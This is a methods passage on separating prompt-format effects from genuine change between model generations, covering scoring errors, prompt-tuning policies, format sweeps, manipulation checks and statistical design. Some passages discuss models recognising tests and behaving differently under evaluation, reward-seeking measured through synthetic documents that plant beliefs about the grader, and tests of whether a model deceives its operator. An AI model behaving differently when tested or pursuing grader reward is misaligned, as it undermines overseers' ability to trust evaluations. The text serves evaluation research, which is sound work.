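Some reported sensitivity to format comes from the scoring method rather than the models. Hua and colleagues, whose study of scoring methods and rankings was discussed earlier, also measured how much each model's accuracy varied across their 12 templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probability it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's, so a model judge isn't always necessary.

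This finding supports the view that current models are robust to format, but weakens the evidence that they are more robust than older ones. If older models were already robust when scored properly, part of the apparent decline in sensitivity comes from better scoring.

Careful scoring doesn't remove all sensitivity to format. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52% of the questions. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

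Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found an even larger scoring error. Their program read only the first character of each reply. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, that character was often the start of a word such as "Let" instead of an answer. The average measured accuracy of five small models fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the stated answer recovered 94% of the loss.

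They then left out this prompt and measured how much the accuracy of ten models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, varied across the other four prompts. Larger models did not consistently vary less. On a sentiment task, accuracy varied by 8 points for Phi-4-mini and by 50 for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice the size. Some of this variation may also come from scoring, because the researchers still read multiple-choice answers from the first character.

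Scoring errors can be large for recent models too. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and may revise it. A rise in accuracy looks like better reasoning, but it can also occur because the scoring program couldn't find the first answer and could find the second. The researchers separated these effects:

change in accuracy = net gain among answers readable both times + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable

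Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU after revision, 13.8 from answers that became readable and 0.7 from changed answers. When the researchers kept the model's reasoning and forced it to add a valid option letter, both before and after revision, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Across eight such tests, forcing a letter closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the gain from changed answers.

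In a smaller, exploratory test of two much larger models, accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points, but in all five cases there was no net gain among answers the program could read both times. It couldn't read 22% to 49% of the first answers, perhaps because these models write long answers and reach the output limit. A newer model can therefore lose points under some prompts even if it reasons the same way under all of them.

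### Other evidence against a steady decline

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt, which fits the optimistic argument that newer models are less sensitive to format. But mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of them. A developer who adopts this design could lose some of the stability gained from size.

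Their measure divides a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" in a question about animals. In the examples they examined, a trivial change to the template substantially altered 60% to 80% of the important contributions even when the answer stayed the same. This suggests that a model may reach its answer differently after a template change, even though the question is graded the same.

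Format still affects recent models' performance when the input is very long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the best format for Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash depended on the model and the length of the input. For Gemini Flash, plain text and tables worked best at 256,000 tokens, but at 512,000 Markdown worked best and plain text ranked near the bottom. In three-quarters of its incorrect answers with Markdown at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 stated that it had insufficient information, so part of the format's effect was on whether the model attempted an answer.

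### A stable new model and an unstable old one

Suppose that the newest generation ignored format completely. Its score would be the same in formats f and g, and the gap between the generations would still change by

D(g) − D(f) = −[Y(old,g) − Y(old,f)]

The gap changes by the full size of the older model's format effect. The scores in this invented example are certainty equivalents in the gambling task.

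| Presentation | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments together | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Payments separate | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who presents the payments separately would report three times as much change as one who presents them together, even though the newer model is perfectly stable.

A comparison can become less accurate when the newer model is less sensitive to format. A format that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the gap between them, but if it lowers only the older model's score, the gap includes that loss.

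Prompt format is therefore less of a problem when comparing two stable models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and an equally stable successor, but it is still a problem in any comparison that goes back to GPT-4.

Comparisons also fail for reasons unrelated to a model's sensitivity to format. A model that answers identically in Markdown and JSON may still run at a different default effort from its predecessor, or may have memorized the test questions during training. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that GPT-5 uses a router to send each conversation to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may therefore involve more than two models.

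### Changes that carry information

A model that ignores irrelevant changes may still respond to meaningful ones, as newer models do to tag questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed their answers in the stability tests, but both became more cautious as the sums of money grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for a gamble with an expected value of $10, but for one with an expected value of $10 million, its certainty equivalent was about 8% below that value. Gemini's went from about 5% below to 15% below. The prompt stated the expected value, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

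Low sensitivity to format is therefore weak evidence about context-dependence. The 31 added sentences in the stability tests come closer to measuring it, because some of them state that the task is part of an AI safety evaluation or a gambling simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 scored zero for added sentences, but that result leaves out some of the sentences, possibly including those about testing. The task is also a gamble with a calculable answer, so a model has little reason to behave differently in a test.

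It isn't always clear which changes a model should ignore. Mikaelson and colleagues consider stability desirable when a change is irrelevant, but accept that different situations may call for different attitudes to risk. One of the added sentences that they expect a genuine preference to ignore states that the game tokens convert to compute credits for the model. Yet in another experiment, they treat linking the tokens to extra processors for the model as a significant change to the task. Opus 5 became more cautious by about half a token in that experiment, so some of its instability in the "sentence added" row may be a reasonable response to new information.

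A change of format can also carry information, so whether a model should ignore it depends on the behaviour being measured. A request written in JSON probably comes from a program. A model could sensibly skip a clarifying question that nobody would read, but its answer to a maths problem should stay the same. A model should ignore the order of two options, however, because the order has no bearing on which is better.

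Some newer models may have become stable by ignoring context as well as format. Mikaelson and colleagues examined how GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 explained choices that maximised expected value. The share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario was 35% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5.6. Context shifted GPT-4o's certainty equivalent in ten of the tested conditions and GPT-5.6's in only one. GPT-5.6 may calculate whenever a prompt supplies numbers, which would lead an evaluator using these scenarios to conclude that context-dependence had almost disappeared. Scenarios without numbers could give a different result.

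## How evaluators separate format effects from generational change

Before comparing two model generations, an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of each candidate and how to treat everything around it. Zhu and colleagues call the first choice the candidate boundary. The candidate may be a model alone or a model with its prompts and tools. They call the second choice the condition policy, which states whether the evaluator will hold the surroundings fixed, match them in meaning or vary them over a list drawn up in advance.

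Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the 4-point gap supports a claim about the models in that harness, but if each ran in a harness built for it, the gap is between two complete systems, each consisting of a model and its harness. Any other important difference between the runs, such as retry limits that differ by accident, is a confound.

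The effect of changing the prompt also depends on whether the prompt is part of the candidate being evaluated. A new prompt tests robustness if the candidate is a model, but creates a different candidate if the original was a product that includes its own prompt.

### Three policies for the prompt

Evaluators usually follow one of three policies, which draw the boundary in different places.

| Policy | Inside the candidate | Claim it supports |
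|---|---|---|
| Identical text for all models | Model | The newer model does better when it reads exactly this text |
| One request through each native template | Model and chat template | The newer model, as released, does better on this request |
| A prompt tuned for each model | Model, chat template and prompt | The newer model does better when someone has adapted the prompt to it |

Giving every model identical prompt text leaves the evaluator no opportunity to favour one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that one fixed wording can rank models. The researchers had a language model reword nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, and tested 34 models on the paraphrases. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. However, the models' average accuracy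 ranged from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart for a paraphrase to reverse their order. Successive releases can be much closer. The paraphrases also left the layout unchanged, so the study doesn't address the biggest weakness of identical text, which is that only one of the models being compared may have been trained on that format.

Native templates avoid this problem and match how people use the models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports a test in which models screened résumés that varied in presentation but not in the candidate's competence. Switching from raw text to the native template raised the share of valid answers from 62% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29% to 58% for Gemma-2-2B, so a raw-text comparison would have understated what both models could do. Even with the template, decisions still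 flipped when the presentation changed. The flip rate fell from 36% to 30% for Llama but rose from 36% to 46% for Gemma.

When each model is run with its own chat template, a gap between generations may come from the template, for example from a default system prompt that only one model's template adds. Evaluators can accept this when making claims about the released models, but not when making claims about what training changed inside them.

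Tuning a prompt for each model reflects what companies do before deployment. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the instructions for five models on eight tasks. They compared the models' rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.23, meaning that only about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. On grade-school maths, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

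Some of this reordering may be chance, because the researchers ran each optimisation only once. The models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Rankings changed less in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, which includes a reasoning model. Best-performing prompts changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks, but o3 Mini stayed first overall.

Tuning lets the evaluator's effort influence the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the test and makes direct comparison difficult. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how large the effect can be for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The researchers gave one model its best prompt and the others their worst or default prompts. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction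 Reaches the Fixed Points*, this could put any of the six models in first place. Rankings still changed when the other models kept their default prompts, which is roughly what happens when an evaluator tunes only the newer generation.

Giving each model the same prompt-tuning budget and scoring it on separate data reduce the risk of mistaking format effects for generational change. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, recommends trying prompts on two to five items, tuning them on 70% to 80% of the data and keeping the rest for the final score. The guidance calls failing to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

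Prompts are harder to tune for tests of behaviour, which the guidance does not cover. In a maths test, the best prompt is the one that produces the highest score. In a test of whether a model deceives its operator, tuning for more deception estimates a worst case, and tuning for a large difference in behaviour between models would help create the result the test is meant to measure. An evaluator can instead tune each prompt until the model understands the task and gives readable answers, without looking at the behaviour being tested.

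NAAIMES advises always scoring all models the same way, but choosing how much to standardise prompts based on the goal. Evaluators can also run more than one prompt policy. If a newer model leads under every policy tested, the choice among them doesn't affect the conclusion. If it leads only with tuned prompts, the evaluator should limit the claim to tuned systems.

### Logging prompts and rerunning old tests

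The easiest check is to save each model's rendered prompt and compare them. With an open model, the evaluator can save the token IDs just before they enter the model. With a closed model, the closest substitute is the full request and response, along with the model version, provider and all settings. NAAIMES recommends starting with a small run and comparing its score with published results, since a misconfigured chat template can be hard to detect from an overall score.

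Evaluators can't see everything that happens to a request after they send it by checking their logs. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Evaluators can catch faults like this by testing whether a setting has its expected effect.

Evaluators next run both the old prompt and a new one on both generations. Suppose an older model scores 60% with the prompt written for it and 58% with a prompt written for its successor, while the newer model scores 63% and 74% on the same prompts. The newer model leads by 3 points with the old prompt and by 16 with the new one. An evaluator who tested each model only with its own prompt would report a gap of 14 points and could not see that most of it depends on the prompt.

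Sometimes an identical rerun is impossible because the newer interface rejects prefill or a temperature of zero. The evaluator then has to design a protocol that works for both models and rerun the older model under it. For such changes, Zhu and colleagues recommend "bridge evaluations", in which the same models take the test under both the old and the new configuration. If their scores shift by similar amounts and their ranking holds, the old and new results can form one linked series; otherwise, they belong in separate series. This check requires several models, since testing only one can't show whether the shift is uniform.

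### Sweeping many formats

Two prompts may not represent the many that an evaluator could have written. FormatSpread, the search tool mentioned earlier, addresses this problem for small changes in layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built it around a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats. The format `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>` has two fields connected by a joiner, the two bars. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separators, joiners, capital letters and numbering style, but it keeps the descriptors' words, so all the resulting formats have the same meaning.

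Small changes can matter a great deal. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Testing every format on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread searches for the extremes:

1. Draw a random sample of formats from the grammar.
2. Represent what is known about each format's accuracy as a probability distribution.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and test the format with the highest value on a small batch of questions.
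4. Update that format's distribution and repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Search for the worst format in the same way with the other half.
6. Report the lowest and highest accuracy, and the difference between them, called the spread.

Thompson sampling runs most of its tests on formats that could still turn out to be the best or worst. With 51,200 tests for 320 formats, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, compared with 4 points when the researchers divided the tests equally. Over 53 tasks, GPT-3.5's median spread was 6.4 points, and its largest was 56.

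Changing the format also sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. These figures are historical, and the Llama scores come from the probabilities of the answer options, a method that can exaggerate sensitivity to format.

Separate spreads for two generations don't show how much the gap between them varies. If each model has a spread of 6 points, the gap may be constant when the same formats suit both, but it can vary by 12 points when the best format for one is the worst for the other. An evaluator should therefore run both models on the same formats and search for the largest and smallest values of the gap, D(f). Retesting the two extreme formats on new questions is also worthwhile, because a format can look extreme partly by luck.

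Multi-prompt evaluation describes the whole range of a model's results, not just the highest and lowest. *State of What Art?* (2024) called for this approach and recommended choosing a summary measure to suit the evaluator's needs. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched models based on T5 when each used the instructions that worked best for it, but fell behind on average because they did badly with many paraphrases of the instructions.

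PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, makes this cheaper. It tests each template on a few questions, balances how often each template and question appears, and estimates the missing results with a model from educational testing. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − β)

In PromptEval's model, θ measures how well the template works, β measures how hard the question is, and σ converts θ − β into a probability. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with as many tests as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as low-end performance for an inexperienced user.

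The simplest version assumes that a template changes the log-odds of success equally on every question. But Sadrieh found that templates help on some examples and hurt on others, so the estimates are probably more reliable for total scores than for individual questions. To compare generations, the evaluator should also subtract one model's score from the other's on each template, because two models can have the same median even if one leads by 10 points on half the templates and trails by 10 on the rest.

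### Moving a format while keeping the content

Swapping prompt formats between models can show whether a result depends on the format or the model, whereas a sweep across many formats shows only that the result varies. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base models with their chat-trained versions on predicting the next decision after a dialogue. Each base model received prompts in plain text (its native format) and in its partner's chat template. Each chat-trained model received prompts in its own template and in plain text. The main comparison used native formats, and the two swapped conditions tested whether the format explained the difference. The researchers also tried 14 other versions of the prompt.

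Evaluators can also swap chat templates between two open model generations that share the necessary special tokens. Suppose the newer model shows a behaviour 70% of the time in its own template and 62% in the older one, while the older model shows it 60% of the time in both. The gap is 10 points with native templates and 2 points when both models use the older template. The smaller gap suggests that the newer template matters, but the newer model may also be behaving oddly because it never trained on the older format. A swap therefore gives stronger evidence when the gap remains than when it disappears.

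Evaluators can rarely swap the chat template of a closed model, but they can still change the visible format of the prompt. Devbunova did this by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. A second person or a program should compare the content of the two versions, since rewriting can easily drop an instruction or reveal an answer.

### Checking that the model registered the context

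If a model behaves the same in two contexts, its behavior may not depend on the context, or the model may not have detected the difference. A manipulation check, as experimental psychologists call it, measures whether the intended change took place. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) shows why it helps to set the standard for this check in advance. The study concerns sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which readers first think the man hunted the deer. The researchers added context sentences that should make this first reading more or less likely, such as one in which the man had been tracking the deer since dawn.

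The researchers' check required the first reading to become more likely in over 70% of the sentence families. The first reading became more likely on average in all 11 models, but only in 48% to 64% of families, so the researchers called the test uninformative. The contexts would have appeared to work if they had looked only at the average.

To test whether a model's behaviour depends on context, an evaluator can copy a sample of conversations and ask the model, in the copies only, what situation the prompt described. That way, the question doesn't influence the behaviour under study. If the newer model correctly reports a live deployment in 95% of copies and the older one in 60%, part of any increase in the behavioural difference between contexts may come from the older model failing to recognise the deployment.

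Discarding the runs in which a model missed the cue could bias the comparison. The remaining runs could differ in other ways, such as having easier scenarios, and more of the older model's runs would be discarded. It is better to report the separation over all runs, alongside the check's results. A correct answer on the check shows only that the model can repeat the description. The model may still represent the situation as a test, even if its output never mentions one.

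Researchers who can train the models can also supply context through training instead of the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training a model on synthetic documents that give it new beliefs about what its grader rewards and what other people want. The prompt text can then be identical in both conditions. The paper suggests that this could help to measure many tendencies that are hard to study when models recognise tests. A comparison between generations, though, also requires checking that the training instils the beliefs equally well in both models.

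### Pairing frozen items with fresh ones

Running fresh items of the same kind beside the old ones helps to separate memory of a test from ability. The estimate of the newer model's extra advantage on old items is

[Y(new,frozen) − Y(new,fresh)] − [Y(old,frozen) − Y(old,fresh)]

If the newer model scores 90% on frozen items and 82% on fresh ones, and the older model scores 75% and 73%, the newer model leads by 15 points on the frozen items and 9 on the fresh ones. Its extra advantage on the frozen items is therefore 6 points. Harder fresh items don't bias this estimate if they lower both models' scores by the same amount.

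Format can also distort comparisons between frozen and fresh test items. GSM-Symbolic rewrites school maths problems with new names and numbers, and lower scores on the rewritten problems can suggest memorisation. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates models with several prompt formats. With a simple natural-language prompt, the drop remained significant only in phi-2 and gemma-2b, and phi-2's drop lost significance after correction for multiple tests. Gemma-2b still fell from 21.0% to 10.9%. A drop that loses significance may still exist, but these results show that evaluators should test frozen and fresh items in more than one format before attributing a difference to memorisation.

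### Scoring content apart from format

Since scoring programs can miss correct answers, an evaluator should report two numbers whose product is the score:

score = share of answers that are readable × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose an older model gives readable answers 95% of the time and 60% of those are right, while a newer model gives readable answers 60% of the time and 90% of those are right. The older model scores 57% overall and the newer one 54%. Reporting the two rates separately shows that the newer model has a formatting problem. Its accuracy among readable answers may still overstate its ability if the unreadable answers belong to harder questions. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes experiments that record whether each output has a valid format separately from what the model decided.

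How a benchmark collects and scores answers can affect which models do well on it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues published results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They asked whether two benchmarks rank models similarly because they test the same concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or because they share a score format. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a label exactly, and free answers that another language model judges.

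Researchers used a regression to test whether benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal ranked models more similarly when they shared a format or a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers divided formats only into those judged by a model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers.

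If a newer generation improves on two benchmarks that both use a model as judge, the second result is weaker confirmation than it seems. The newer model may have become safer, or it may write in a style that judge models score more highly. A third benchmark with a different score format would help distinguish these explanations. The study's broad patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024, but it concerns how benchmarks collect and score answers, not the layout of their prompts. Its concepts are also broad, and tests of different aspects of refusal could reasonably give different results.

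### Two generations, two contexts and two formats

A test of whether format affects the growth of context-dependence needs at least eight cells, one for every combination of two generations, two contexts and two formats. Let R(m,c,f) be the rate of a behaviour for model m in context c and format f. The evaluator subtracts three times:

S(m,f) = R(m,A,f) − R(m,B,f)

G(f) = S(new,f) − S(old,f)

T = G(JSON) − G(plain)

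S is the behavioural separation, G is its growth between generations, and T is the three-way contrast, which measures how much the growth depends on format. In the earlier example, separation grew by 20 points in the first format and not at all in the second, so T (second minus first) is −20. The following table gives another invented example, with 400 runs in each cell.

| Model | Format | Context A | Context B | Separation |
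|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Plain | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| New | Plain | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Old | JSON | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| New | JSON | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

Separation grows by 12 points in plain text and 3 in JSON, so T is −9. To judge whether this could be chance, the evaluator needs its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. When independent rates are subtracted, their variances add. If every rate is near 50%, an estimate that combines k cells with n runs each has a standard error of

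√(k × 0.25 ÷ n)

| Estimate | Cells | Standard error with 400 runs per cell | 95% margin | Runs per cell for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 1 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 | 384 |
| Separation | 2 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 | 768 |
| Growth in separation | 4 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 | 1,537 |
| Effect of format on growth | 8 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 | about 3,070 |

Context-dependence grew by 12 points in plain text, which is statistically significant given the margin of 9.8, and by 3 points in JSON, which is not. These results don't establish that it grew only in plain text, because the 95% interval for the difference in growth (JSON minus plain text) runs from about −23 to +5 points, a range compatible with a large effect of format and with none. The average growth over both formats is estimated more precisely, at 7.5 points with a margin of 6.9.

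A 5-point margin of error on the three-way contrast requires about 24,600 runs in total. With that many runs, the test would detect a true 5-point contrast only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 6,270 runs per cell.

These figures assume independent runs, but evaluators often run the same scenario many times. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same item of a coding benchmark. With a correlation of 0.59, 400 runs split evenly across 40 scenarios give about as much information about an overall rate as 63 independent runs. Using the same scenarios in all eight cells recovers some of the lost information, because differences in difficulty that affect every cell equally cancel out. The evaluator can calculate T for each scenario and base the standard error on how much T varies between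 scenarios.

### Why more runs do not replace more formats

The eight-cell design provides no evidence about XML or Markdown, however many runs it has. An evaluator who wants to generalize to prompts in general has to treat the formats as a sample of possible formats, just as the scenarios are a sample of possible situations.

Suppose the growth in separation varies between formats with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the evaluator chooses V formats at random and uses n runs per cell in each, the variance of the average growth, in squared percentage points, is

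36 ÷ V + 10,000 ÷ (V × n)

The first term comes from the choice of formats and the second from chance in the runs. Only V appears in the first term, so extra runs don't reduce it.

| Formats | Runs per cell in each format | Total runs | Standard error of average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 3.9 points |
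| 10 | 300 | 12,000 | 2.6 points |

Doing ten times as many runs in one format barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original number of runs over ten formats more than halves the error. The usual confidence interval leaves out the error that comes from the choice of format. Messing shows in simulations that such intervals contain the true value less often as the number of test items grows, because they narrow around a result specific to one prompt or judge.

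The best number of formats depends on how much format affects the results of a particular test. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the main sources of variation before adding prompts, judges or repetitions. NIST, the US standards institute, also recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation, and demonstrated them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

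### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim about generational change only if they know what the evaluator changed along with the model. A report should therefore include:

- the candidate boundary, and which other conditions were fixed, matched or varied;
- the exact model versions, providers, dates, reasoning settings, output limits and harness versions;
- the rendered prompts, or the full requests where the developer hides the template;
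- how the evaluator chose and tuned the prompts, on which model, with what budget and on which data;
- the rate in every combination of generation, context and format, with the number of scenarios and runs;
- the results of manipulation checks, and the shares of refusals, unreadable answers and failed tool calls;
- the scoring method, including the judge's instructions and its agreement with people;
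- the smallest and largest generational gap over the formats tested, and an interval for the three-way contrast.

The claim should name these conditions. For the invented example above, an accurate claim would be: "With native templates, separation grew by an average of 7.5 points over plain text and JSON (95% interval 0.6 to 14.4). The test was too small to show whether the growth depended on format."
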